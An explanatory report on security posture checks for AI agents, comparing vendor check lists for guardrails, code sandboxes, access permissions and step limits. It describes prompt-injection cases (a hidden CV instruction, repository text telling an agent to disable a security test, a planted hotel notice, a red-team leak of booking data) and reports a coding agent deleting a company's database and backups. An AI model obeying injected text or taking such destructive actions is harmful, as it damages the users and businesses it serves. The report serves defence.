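# Posture checks for deployed AI agents: guardrails, code-execution limits, internal access and recursion limits

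## What is a posture check on an AI agent?

A posture check tests whether a system's configuration meets a stated rule, and it can be done before anyone attacks the system. For an AI agent, the rule might be that code must not run on a machine with open internet access, or that a run must end after a fixed number of steps. Scanning software or a person with a checklist compares the agent's settings with the rule and records any mismatch as a finding, usually with a severity label that sets the order of repair.

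An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results until a task ends. The term has no settled definition. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, offers a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. Configuration matters because these tools let an agent do more harm than a chatbot that misleads its reader. With the wrong permissions, an agent can email a salary file to a stranger or delete a database. Much of this risk depends on four controls: guardrails, which filter what enters and leaves the model; limits on running code; limits on which files the agent can open for which user; and caps on how long it can run.

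### The agent loop and where the controls act

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents differ in detail but run on the same pattern:

1. Input: the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message.
2. Model call: the harness sends the prompt to the model, which generates text.
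3. Proposed action: the text is either a reply to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder.
4. Tool result: the harness runs the tool and appends the output to the prompt.
5. Next call: the harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a reply instead of a tool call.

The model only produces text. Other software acts on that text, for example by opening a file or running a command, so there is room for a control at almost every stage.

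An input guardrail filters what reaches the model. It can act on the user's message at stage 1, and on documents and tool results between stages 4 and 5. If it filters only the user's messages, every web page and file the agent reads gets through unfiltered. At stage 3, an output guardrail checks a reply before the user sees it, or a proposed tool call before the harness runs it.

Limits on code execution apply at stage 4 when the tool is a code interpreter, which runs code written by the model. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, processes and networks the code can reach, and egress rules determine whether the code can send anything out of that environment. A sandbox may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin notes that in Codex it applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools that a user connects from other servers must enforce their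 own limits.

Access settings also take effect at stage 4, because a tool opens files with someone's credentials. Under delegated permission, the agent can access only what its user is allowed to access, while maker authentication lets it act with its creator's credentials regardless of who is using it. Another setting controls who may start the loop.

A step limit caps the number of model calls or tool calls in one run, so it acts on the return from stage 5 to stage 2. Without a cap, the basic loop ends only when the model stops requesting tools, and an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Filling the prompt does not reliably end the run either, because Codex automatically condenses the history when it grows too long. A recursion limit caps how deeply agents can be nested when a tool call starts another agent with its own loop. Some frameworks use the term "recursion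 limit" for a step limit.

### An invented help-desk agent

Suppose a technician in a company's IT department builds a help-desk agent with an ordinary design and shares it with all 5,000 staff. The agent uses IT and HR files to answer questions, and it opens them with the technician's credentials. When a warehouse worker asks about parental leave, the file server records the request as the technician's. The agent also has a code interpreter, which can add up leave balances in a spreadsheet and runs on a network with open access to the public internet. It has no input guardrail or step limit.

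A posture check could report all of this without sending the agent a message, and it could also report the combination, which is worse than any one item alone. Security practitioners call an agent's combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". The help-desk agent has all three, since it can access the HR files, it reads whatever staff upload or its code downloads, and its interpreter can connect to external systems. Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to forbid any agent from having all three in higher-risk uses.

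### Attackers, users and the agent's own errors

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), written for an early agent that used a web browser, sorts risks by their source: a hostile website, a user who asks for something harmful, or a mistake by the model. This division still applies to agents that do far more than browse.

Attackers can use prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow their instructions. In the direct form, someone types the text into the agent. In the indirect form, the agent reads the text in a web page, email or document, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. David C traces the weakness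 to how language models work. Programmers brought SQL injection, an older attack on databases, under control by keeping commands separate from the data a database stores. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that text is the company's instruction or a sentence from a stranger's document. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

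The attacks have also become harder to recognise. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on human staff. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that used an email written to look like routine office business. It worked in half of the tests with one particular user request.

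Users can cause harm without any hidden text. An employee of the invented company who asks the help-desk agent what a colleague earns may be curious, careless or malicious. Because the agent reads HR files with its maker's permissions, it can disclose the salary whatever the employee's motive.

An agent can cause harm through its own errors, even without an attacker or a bad request. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the Operator model on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. This was a small test of an old model, and agents have improved a great deal since, but they now also have access to more valuable things.

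In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a startup whose software runs car-rental businesses, in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with a machine-written summary, attributes the deletion to a misread routine task. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, which relays the founder's account, adds that the agent needed only one call to the cloud provider, whose system let that call erase the backups too.

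The source of a failure determines which control could have stopped it. At PocketOS, credentials without permission to delete production data would have prevented the loss. An input guardrail against injected instructions would not have helped because there were none, and a step limit would not have stopped a deletion made in a single call.

### Enforced controls and instructions

Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that when the founder of PocketOS asked the agent for an explanation, it replied in part, "I violated every principle I was given". A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but this reply does suggest that the agent's prompt contained rules of conduct. The outcome shows that nothing outside the model stopped the deletion.

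An instruction is text that the model processes along with the rest of the prompt and usually follows. An enforced control is software or infrastructure outside the model that permits or blocks an action regardless of what the model writes. The maker of the help-desk agent could add "show staff only the files they may see" to its instructions, but a persistent user or a planted document might get round it. If the file server checked the employee's permissions instead, the restricted file would never reach the prompt, and no wording could extract it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes the rule "The model is never the control" from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who recommend this change.

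AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* extends the same point to the whole design, arguing that fixed limits outside the model should govern which tools an agent can use, what operations it can perform and what data it can reach. The organizations behind these sources sell or advise on security, but the argument does not depend on their products. Companies have long set similar limits on human staff. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie convincingly, so the payment system caps the refund.

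OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that instructions improve an agent's judgement but are a weak defence on their own. In its worked example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains text telling the agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. Repository rules block the change, and the agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage does not reach the live product.

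Guardrails fall between the two. A guardrail is an enforced control because it sits outside the main model and can block an action. But its decision often comes from a classifier, a second, smaller model that estimates whether a text is an attack and can be wrong. Frontier Model Forum therefore separates probabilistic controls, such as classifiers, from deterministic ones, such as sandboxes and network rules, which give the same answer every time. A posture check may report "guardrail on" and "sandbox on" side by side, even though the reliability of the two protections is quite different.

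### From cloud scanning to agents

Automated checks of system settings are older than AI agents. Dempsey, Eavy and Moore (2017) described "defect checks" in *Automation Support for Security Control Assessments*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These checks compare a system's actual state with a desired state, both recorded as data. They argued for automation because systems change so fast that a manual assessment can be out of date by the time someone finishes writing it.

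Cloud computing turned the method into a product category. A cloud customer could expose a database to the public with one wrong setting. In *Cloud Security Posture Management*, written for the security vendor Bitglass, Nguyen (2019) described a relatively new class of tools to catch such mistakes. The CyberWire's *Cloud Security Posture Management (CSPM) (noun)* (2023) tentatively credits the research firm Gartner with the name and traces the tools back to the vulnerability scanners of the early 2000s.

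Vendors then extended the scanners to AI. The checks for AI services in Microsoft's *AI security posture management* are still recognisably cloud checks, such as whether a service restricts the networks that can reach it. By January 2026, Microsoft was describing findings about agents themselves. One flags an agent that is at high risk of indirect prompt injection and lacks proper guardrails. Another flags an agent that combines high autonomy with a high injection risk, and recommends adding human approval. These findings depend on what an agent's tools can do together, so a scanner can't produce them by checking any single setting.

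A posture check differs from red-teaming, in which people attack a running system to find its weaknesses. For Operator, OpenAI recruited outside testers in twenty countries, who tried prompt injections and other ways around the safeguards, sometimes on mock websites to avoid real harm. Red-teaming provides evidence about an agent's behaviour, but only for the attacks the testers thought of and the version they attacked. A posture check provides no such evidence, but it can cover every agent in a company each night.

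Runtime monitoring tracks what the agent does while it works. David C advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. His reasoning is that an attacker will probably need several attempts, and the failed calls may give an early warning. Monitoring can catch problems that nobody foresaw when configuring the agent, but it has to be quick. The nine seconds at PocketOS would have left a human responder almost no time to act.

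### Present, well set and effective

Suppose the invented company responds to its findings by switching on an input guardrail, and the next scan passes. That result could mean any of three things. The differences are partly visible in NIST's standard definition of a *security control assessment*, which is an evaluation of how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

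The weakest claim is that the control is present. A stronger one is that it is well set, and Dempsey and colleagues give a plain illustration of the gap. An organisation's policy is to lock an account after three failed logins, and a scan finds a device that locks after five. The lockout is on, and the device still fails the check. The strongest claim is that the control is effective, meaning that it prevents the harm it exists to prevent. For the help-desk agent the claims come apart like this:

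| Control | Present | Well set | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | A filter is running | It covers documents and tool results as well as typed messages, and blocks what it flags | Planted instructions do not change the agent's actions, and ordinary questions still get answers |
| Limit on code execution | The interpreter runs in a sandbox | The sandbox can reach only the addresses the work requires | Code that tries to send an HR file outside the company fails |
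| User access | The agent uses delegated permission | The permissions on the files are themselves correct | An employee without HR rights gets nothing from restricted HR files |
| Step limit | A cap exists | The cap is a little above what normal tasks need | A looping run stops before it does costly damage |

The word "test" in a scanner's output can mean that the scanner only compared a stored setting with a desired value, which counts as the test method in the scheme that Dempsey and colleagues describe. OpenAI asks for more when validating agents. Validation should show the control working at the boundary, under normal use and realistic failure, with a record of what the agent attempted and what actually happened. Reading the settings can establish that a guardrail is on and covers the right inputs, but someone has to run the agent to learn whether the guardrail stops anything.

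## What do the published checks test, and how do they test it?

Most published checks read an agent's settings without running the agent. Cloud providers and security vendors put their check lists online. The lists differ largely because some scanners query a platform for its stored settings, while others search the developer's code. Other checks are questionnaires, which depend on the owner's answers, or audits in which testers send hostile inputs to the running agent.

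### AWS: networks, encryption and authorisation

On June 30, 2026, AWS released a set of AI checks for Security Hub CSPM, its scanner for cloud settings. AWS's *AI Security Best Practices standard in Security Hub CSPM* lists 31 checks, which AWS calls controls. Of these, 23 concern SageMaker, a service for building and hosting machine-learning models. They test, for example, whether a data scientist's notebook has direct internet access. One concerns the encryption of data sources in Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use language models. The other seven concern AgentCore, the service on which customers run agents.

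AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the condition under which each of the seven fails:

| Part of the agent | The check fails if |
|---|---|
| Runtime, where the agent itself runs | Its network mode is public |
| Gateway, which receives requests from clients | It accepts requests without authorisation |
| Gateway | The customer does not control its encryption key |
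| Memory | The customer does not control its encryption key |
| Custom browser | Its network mode is public |
| Custom browser | Session recording is off or has nowhere to store the recordings |
| Custom code interpreter | Its network mode is public or "sandbox" |

The check in the last row, AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, passes only if the interpreter runs inside a virtual private cloud (VPC), which is the customer's own private network within AWS. An interpreter in the network mode called "Sandbox" fails; according to AWS, that mode still exposes the interpreter to the internet. The check tests only the network mode, not the rules a customer can add about which traffic may leave the VPC, so an interpreter in a VPC with an open route to the internet would pass.

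The documentation also lists some smaller gaps. The runtime check produces no findings for runtimes that take their network settings from a separate resource called a "capacity provider". The gateway encryption check confirms that the customer has chosen a key, but not that the key still exists.

None of the seven checks tests for a guardrail or a step limit, and neither do the other 24 in the standard. AWS's *Security Checks Reference* describes a separate assessment tool, offered as sample code, with 51 checks. Three of its 13 Bedrock checks test whether guardrails exist and apply, whether access rules force their use, and whether automated workflows have them attached. Its 13 AgentCore checks don't cover guardrails, and none of the 51 covers step limits. The tool has a "not applicable" status for cases with nothing to inspect, and AWS gives "no guardrails configured" as an example. An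 account with no guardrails might therefore get a neutral result from some of the guardrail checks instead of a failure.

### One rule from setting to finding

Suppose a developer creates an AgentCore gateway and leaves it open to requests from anyone who can reach it over the network. The finding comes about in five steps:

1. The gateway has a setting, AuthorizerType, with the value NONE.
2. The new configuration triggers a rule in AWS Config, a service that records how a customer's resources are set up. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-gateway-authorizer-enabled* has a single condition: a gateway with the value NONE is non-compliant.
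3. Security Hub turns that result into a finding with the status FAILED. The record names the gateway and the check, and carries a severity label. AWS's *Samples of control findings* shows the same layout for another check, with the workflow status "NEW" because nobody has dealt with the problem yet.
4. The developer sets up authorisation, and the change triggers the rule again.
5. Security Hub changes the status of the existing finding to PASSED. AWS's *Generating and updating control findings* explains that the record also keeps the previous status, so an auditor can see that the gateway was once open.

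The check sends no requests to the gateway. It establishes only that some form of authorisation exists, so an authoriser passes whether it admits three of a company's employees or all 5,000.

A check can also pass because there was nothing to inspect. According to AWS's *Evaluating compliance status and control status*, an account with no gateways gets a PASSED finding for the gateway check. A check's overall status excludes findings that an administrator has suppressed, so the check can show as passed while a known fault remains. If AWS Config is not recording the relevant resource type, the result is a warning. Someone reading a dashboard therefore needs to know how many agents the scanner inspected as well as how many passed.

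### Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks: who can use the agent, and as whom

Microsoft has published a list of ten common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little or no programming. Security staff look for them with 17 ready-made queries in Defender, Microsoft's security product. The queries also read stored settings, but the list has a very different emphasis from AWS's.

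Three of the ten concern access: agents that a whole organisation can use, agents that require no sign-in, and agents that use maker authentication. Another three concern agents that can reach other systems by making web requests that bypass Microsoft's managed connectors, by sending email to outside addresses or to addresses the model chooses, or by using tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software. Two concern neglect: agents that are unused or have unused connections, and agents whose owner has left the company. The remaining two concern passwords or keys written directly into the agent, and agents that choose their own actions but have no instructions.

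Some of these findings are more a reason to review an agent than evidence of a fault. The MCP query flags any agent that has an MCP tool, and many useful agents have one. The check for missing instructions, by contrast, could pass too many agents. Its stated test is whether instructions are absent, so a single vague sentence could be enough to pass. Instructions are also not an enforced control.

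None of the ten checks looks for a missing guardrail, an unsafe code interpreter or a missing step limit. But findings Microsoft described in January 2026 show that its cloud scanner flags some agents that lack guardrails, so a company using both products gets wider coverage than this list suggests.

Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Recommendations* lists 13 risks that its scanner can report for agents in online business software. On access, the list overlaps heavily with Microsoft's. The scanner looks for agents that have missing or outdated authentication, have more rights than they need, or can reach sensitive files. It also reports any agent that does not use delegated permission, including one that runs under a shared service account instead of its maker's account. It also checks for dormant agents, missing audit logs and failure to mask personal data.

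Three of the 13 findings report problems with the scan itself. Either the scanner's credentials have stopped working, nobody has connected one of the agent's applications to the scanner, or errors are disrupting the scan. These findings are useful because a scanner that cannot log in to a platform will find no faults there, and a manager could wrongly conclude that the platform has none.

Two more checks read text. One reports an agent whose maker wrote malicious instructions into it. The other searches the last 30 days of chat transcripts for users who tried to manipulate an agent. The second is monitoring, not a posture check, because it can only report an attack that has already happened.

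Scanners like these work from what a platform has recorded, so they can miss an agent that an employee runs on a laptop. A setting may also be correct while the permissions it relies on are wrong. If a company has accidentally given everyone access to its salary folder, an agent with delegated permission will open the folder for everyone.

### Source-code scanners: the home of step limits

In many agent frameworks (software kits for building agents), the step limit is a number in the developer's code. A scanner that reads the code can look for that number, but one that queries a cloud platform may miss it.

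Trustabl's *Policy index* lists more than 170 rules for an open-source scanner that covers nine toolkits. Six of the rules look for a missing cap:

- One applies to Google's ADK and reports a looping agent with no maximum number of iterations.
- Two report the same omission in LangChain, one for each of two programming languages.
- Two apply to AutoGen, where several agents can talk to each other. One looks for a cap on the rounds of conversation, and the other for a cap on automatic replies when an agent can run code.
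- One reports a tool loop without a stated bound in Vercel's AI toolkit.

The index has no such rule for OpenAI's or Anthropic's agent toolkits, or for CrewAI or Pydantic AI, so a project built on one of those could run without a cap and still pass.

Most of the six rules look for an "explicit" limit. If the framework has its own cap, a finding means only that the developer did not choose a number. Trustabl assigns every rule a confidence value. These six have values of 0.60 or 0.70, compared with 0.90 for several rules that detect an agent evaluating code it has just received.

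In projects built with OpenAI's toolkit, Trustabl's scanner reports a missing input guardrail only when the agent also has a risky capability, such as access to files, web search or an MCP server. A separate rule covers output guardrails on agents that fetch outside content. The code-execution rules check for tools that start other programs and for AutoGen agents that run code directly on the host machine instead of in a container, a common kind of sandbox.

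Drako, another code scanner, documents 79 rules that cover many of the same problems. It reports agent loops without an iteration limit, missing defences against prompt injection, and tool results that reach the model unfiltered. It also traces calls between agents to find circular dependencies, in which a call from one agent to another can lead back to the first. Of the checks in these lists, this comes closest to testing for recursion in the strict sense.

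Some of Drako's rules test whether a project uses Drako. The rule on spending caps looks for a budget in Drako's configuration file, and the rule on policy versions fails any project without a connection to Drako's platform. A company that caps its spending through its model provider could still fail the spending cap rule.

That problem affects code scanning generally. A scanner reads only what developers wrote, so it reports a fault that does not exist when the cap, filter or sandbox is in the system where the agent is deployed. Scanners also miss real faults, because a limit in the code may apply to a function that the live agent never uses. If an employee builds an agent by filling in forms, there may be no source code to scan.

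### Asking the owner and sending probes

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven questions for the person responsible for an agent. They cover the agent's identity and permissions, record-keeping, human oversight, the model's built-in defences, limits on what tools may do, screening of inputs and outputs, and whether anyone has tested the agent against prompt injection. None of them covers step limits. The result is a list of protections already in place and others to consider.

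A questionnaire can cover things that no scanner can detect, such as whether anybody has carried out a test. But the answers are limited by what the owner knows. Google asks in one question whether the agent checks incoming requests for attacks and cleans its responses. The owner of an agent that filters typed messages but not documents could honestly say yes, and the gap would go unnoticed. Google describes the exercise as a way to start conversations, which seems the right use for it.

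AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents released in mid-2025, combines an audit with tests of how the agent behaves. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists the standard's six areas as data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, the tests use more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, which the standard's maintainers update every quarter. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in promoting this approach, but the design addresses a weakness of settings checks.

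The standard sometimes treats a control and its test as separate requirements. Aguardic, a compliance vendor, describes four mandatory reliability requirements, including restricting unsafe tool calls and having a third party test tool calls. An agent with a restriction that doesn't work might meet the restriction requirement but should fail the testing one. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes nine security requirements, including input filtering, access limits and tests of whether an attacker can manipulate the agent into taking actions it shouldn't.

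Probing has the same blind spots as red-teaming. Changing the model or adding a tool can make its results out of date the next day, while an AWS rule runs again whenever the configuration changes. Probes can also miss a fault that a settings scanner would easily find. For example, an agent that uses its maker's credentials behaves normally until someone asks for a file they should not have.

### Government guidance is still in preparation

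NIST is working on security control overlays for agents, with one planned for single agents and another for systems of several agents. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls that adapts a general baseline to a particular use.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists the agent overlays among its proposed use cases. The project took that name on October 20, 2026, to comply with an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By then, the only overlay text NIST had released for comment was an annotated outline from January 2026, which concerns predictive AI. For agents, companies are left with lists from vendors and private standards.

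### How the lists cover the four controls

The table compares the lists that name specific settings, code patterns or questions. "None" means the list has no check aimed at that control.

| List | Guardrails | Code execution | Internal access | Step or recursion limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AI standard, 31 checks | None | Network mode of custom code interpreters | Whether a gateway requires authorisation | None |
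| AWS sample tool, 51 checks | Three checks for Bedrock, none for AgentCore | Network settings of the runtime only | Overly broad or unused permissions | None |
| Microsoft, ten misconfigurations | None | None | Broad sharing, missing sign-in, maker authentication | None |
| Palo Alto Networks, 13 risks | Masking of sensitive data only | None | Missing sign-in, excess rights, no delegated permission | None |
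| Google, seven questions | Screening of inputs and outputs | General limits on tools | Narrow credentials for the agent | None |
| Trustabl, more than 170 rules | Missing input and output guardrails in OpenAI's toolkit | Code evaluation, shell access, missing container | None | Six rules across four toolkits |
| Drako, 79 rules | Missing injection defence, unfiltered tool results | Code evaluation, missing container | Shared credentials, but not who may use the agent | Missing iteration limits, circular calls |

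Only the two code scanners check for step limits, probably because the limit is often set in the code, where a scanner can read it. Neither scanner checks which employees can use an agent, probably because an administrator usually decides that after the developer has finished, so the setting is not in the code.

So none of these lists covers all four controls well. A company will learn little about runaway loops if it scans only its cloud settings, and little about who can open the HR files if it scans only its code.

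### What platforms switch on by default

A missing check matters less if the platform already provides the protection. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio turns on sign-in, a prompt-injection filter and other guardrails by default. Tools use the credentials of the person using the agent unless the maker changes the setting, which triggers a warning. This may explain why Microsoft's list of ten misconfigurations does not include a missing guardrail. But Microsoft also says in the same article that maker authentication is the default for "certain tools", so an administrator can't assume that every tool uses the user's credentials.

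Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents, has weaker defaults. Adversa AI's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Security Risks*, a vendor's assessment based largely on AWS's documentation, reports that input and output guardrails are off until the customer creates them and attaches them to an agent, and that user confirmation before tool calls is off by default. Isolation between sessions is on, and AWS logs calls to the service, but recording the agent's reasoning and the contents of its tool calls requires extra setup. Adversa AI concludes that the default configuration has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

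The gap in AWS's standard is more serious than the gap in Microsoft's list. A customer can build a Bedrock agent without ever attaching a guardrail, and none of the 31 checks will flag it.

The default and the check match more closely for the network setting. Trend Micro's *Protect AgentCore Runtime with VPC* states that AgentCore runtimes start in public mode, which fails AWS's check. AWS's *NetworkConfiguration*, a reference page for programmers, lists the network mode as a required field with two values, public or VPC, so the default that Trend Micro describes probably comes from the tools people use to create runtimes.

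### How often public projects declare limits

Lists of checks describe what a scanner looks for, but not how often it finds a problem. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, attempted such a count for coding agents. The study covered 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found 6,145 AI agent configuration files in 846 of them. The other repositories were in the sample because Madatha also searched for workflow files, which make GitHub run tasks such as tests automatically.

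Madatha could not observe the agents at work, so the study used indirect measures. It searched each file for permission settings to gauge limits on what the agent may do. It used the number of saved revisions to gauge maintenance, and exact copies across repositories to gauge uncontrolled sharing. It also used a pattern search to look for exposed passwords and keys.

Explicit permission limits appeared in 31 of the 6,145 agent files (0.5%), compared with 33% of GitHub's workflow files. Madatha calls this result indicative only, because agent tools have no common way of writing permissions and six of the search program's 37 matches were wrong.

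An agent whose file declares no permissions may still have limits, because the coding tool may apply its own or the user may have set them outside the repository. Files for Anthropic's Claude tools also make up 89% of the agent files, so the result is weak evidence about other products. The study does support the narrower claim that developers seldom write limits into the files they share.

No figure exists for how many deployed agents run without a step limit. Madatha concluded that configuration files of this kind cannot show whether an agent's execution is bounded. The files adjust a finished product whose loop is in the vendor's software. The code scanners can look for a step limit because they read programs that build an agent from scratch.

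The study's most prominent result is that 10.1% of the configuration files were exact copies of files in other repositories, after an adjustment for GitHub's own copying feature. The paper presents this as a fact about agent configurations, but roughly 80% of the 30,600 or so files it counts are ordinary workflow files, so the rate for agent files alone could be higher or lower. The figures on revisions are clearer because they cover agent files specifically. They show that 58% of agent files had never changed since they were first saved, although half of them were no more than about four months old. The paper does not test whether weak management leads to incidents. Madatha also develops a tool for managing such files.

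### The help-desk agent on two lists

Microsoft illustrates its list with a help-desk agent. A member of a support team connects the agent to a company database and turns off sign-in because they expect only colleagues to use it. Microsoft says the agent has more than half of the ten risks on its list, and that security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates one like it.

The invented help-desk agent from earlier has a different mix of faults. Assume that staff have to sign in, and that the technician could have built the same design on either Copilot Studio or AgentCore:

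| Fault | Does Microsoft's list catch it? | Do AWS's seven AgentCore checks catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff can use the agent | Yes, through the query for broad sharing | No, because sign-in is enough to pass |
| It opens files with the technician's credentials | Yes, through the query for maker authentication | No |
| Its code interpreter runs on an open network | No | Yes, if the interpreter is a custom one in public mode |
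| It has no input guardrail | No, but Copilot Studio supplies one by default | No |
| It has no step limit | No | No |

The two lists catch none of the same problems. Following Microsoft's checks, the technician would fix the credentials and the sharing but leave the interpreter on its open network. Following AWS's, the technician would move the interpreter to a private network, but a warehouse worker could still ask for a colleague's salary.

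If the technician had written the agent in code, Drako's rules would probably have reported the missing step limit and the missing defence against injection. Drako has no rule about how many employees can use the agent. None of the three lists has a rule for the lethal trifecta as a combination, so a person would have to spot it by reading the separate findings together.

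## Do input and output guardrails stop attacks and mistakes?

Guardrails stop many simple attacks and some mistakes, but a determined attacker can usually get past them. Their quality also varies widely. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen filters on the same simulated agent tasks, each set to raise few false alarms. The best caught 82% of planted instructions and the worst caught less than 1%, but a posture check that looks only for an active guardrail would pass all fifteen.

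### How a guardrail decides

A guardrail takes text or a proposed tool call and returns a decision, such as pass, block or ask a person. The simplest kind applies a fixed rule, such as blocking every email the help-desk agent tries to send outside the company. Such a rule catches only what its writer thought to describe, so rules work poorly against prompt injection, where an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways.

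A trained classifier handles varied wording better. Developers train a small language model on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. The classifier gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the guardrail blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

Reducing false alarms can make a classifier miss almost all attacks. At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard, a freely available classifier, caught nearly three-quarters of the planted instructions in one of Liu's test sets, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless texts. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless texts, it caught 2% of the planted instructions. One harmless text, a message confirming a password change, got the maximum score of 1.00.

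A guardrail can also use a second, general-purpose model as a judge. Liu gave the judge the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the agent do something the user had not requested. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", so developers can set a threshold for a judge too. A judge's advantage is that it can use context, for example to treat an instruction to forward an invoice as suspicious if it came from a stranger's email rather than from the user. But a judge is slower than a small classifier, its verdict depends on how the developer worded the question, and hostile text can mislead it because it is also a language model.

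### What a guardrail can inspect at each point

| Position | What the guardrail can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Attacks and forbidden requests that the user types | Anything hidden in the files and web pages the agent reads later |
| Retrieved document | Instructions planted in a file, email or web page | False statements that look like ordinary content |
| Tool result | Instructions planted in database records or search results | Anything the tool did besides returning the result |
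| Proposed tool call | The tool's name and its inputs, such as an email's recipient | Hidden effects of a program that the call starts |
| Final reply | Private data or banned content in the text | Actions the agent has already taken |

Even all five positions may leave gaps. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* and listed two other ways hostile text can reach an agent: through the descriptions that come with outside tools and through the agent's stored memory.

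The consulting firm Milliman built a travel assistant for Cornwall, England, to test a single input guardrail, which checked whether a user's message was about travel. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes how the security company DeepKeep attacked the agent through its public address, without access to the code. DeepKeep reported nine findings. The agent disclosed what appeared to be another customer's booking, changed the structure of the hotel database and confirmed an unauthorised free night.

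In one of Milliman's examples, a hotel owner put a false safety notice in the hotel's database record. When a user later asked about available rooms, the agent repeated the notice as fact. No filter on user messages could have prevented the error, because the user's message was harmless.

Injection filters also miss the agent's own mistakes, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Rules on proposed tool calls can still help, because a rule that holds every deletion for human approval applies whatever the cause. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that prompt injection in an agent with tools is a problem of authorisation, not of content. But most public tests of guardrails cover attacks, so there is little evidence on how often guardrails catch an agent's own mistakes.

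### Most alerts are false when attacks are rare

Suppose an agent receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. Its guardrail detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless messages.

- The guardrail flags 95 of the 100 attacks and misses five.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, which is 9,999 false alarms.
- Of the 10,094 alerts in total, only 95 are real, or about one in 106.

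The guardrail performs as advertised, but most of its alerts are false because harmless messages outnumber attacks by about 10,000 to one. If 10,000 of the million messages were attacks, the same guardrail would produce 9,500 true alerts and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half of its alerts would be real. With only 100 attacks, even a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate would leave about 1,000 false alerts alongside the 95 true ones.

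How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alert. Staff who review 10,094 alerts to find 95 attacks will probably start dismissing them. If the guardrail blocks flagged messages automatically, it turns away 9,999 legitimate requests. That may be acceptable if one attack could empty a bank account and a blocked user can try again, but it is hard to justify for an agent that answers questions about parental leave.

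Milliman tested DeepKeep's own product on user messages to the travel assistant. The product caught 94% of attacks and wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate requests, so both error rates were below the agreed limit of 10%. But at the same rates, most alerts would be false if attacks were rare. For example, a million messages containing 100 attacks would produce 94 true alerts and 39,996 false ones. Milliman does not say how many messages the test used, and DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the result.

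False alarms also add up within a task, because an agent reads several tool results before it finishes. ProtectAI v2, another freely available classifier, flagged 30% of the harmless tool results in one of Liu's sets. With about 3.5 results per task, it would have stopped 69% of the tasks.

### An attacker can try again

If each attack has a 5% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. After 50 attempts, it is about 92%.

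Real attempts are not independent, so the estimate can be too high. A classifier with a fixed threshold gives the same text the same score every time, so sending an identical message 14 times is no more likely to get past it than sending it once. Some agents and tasks are also much harder to attack than others, and an average does not show this variation.

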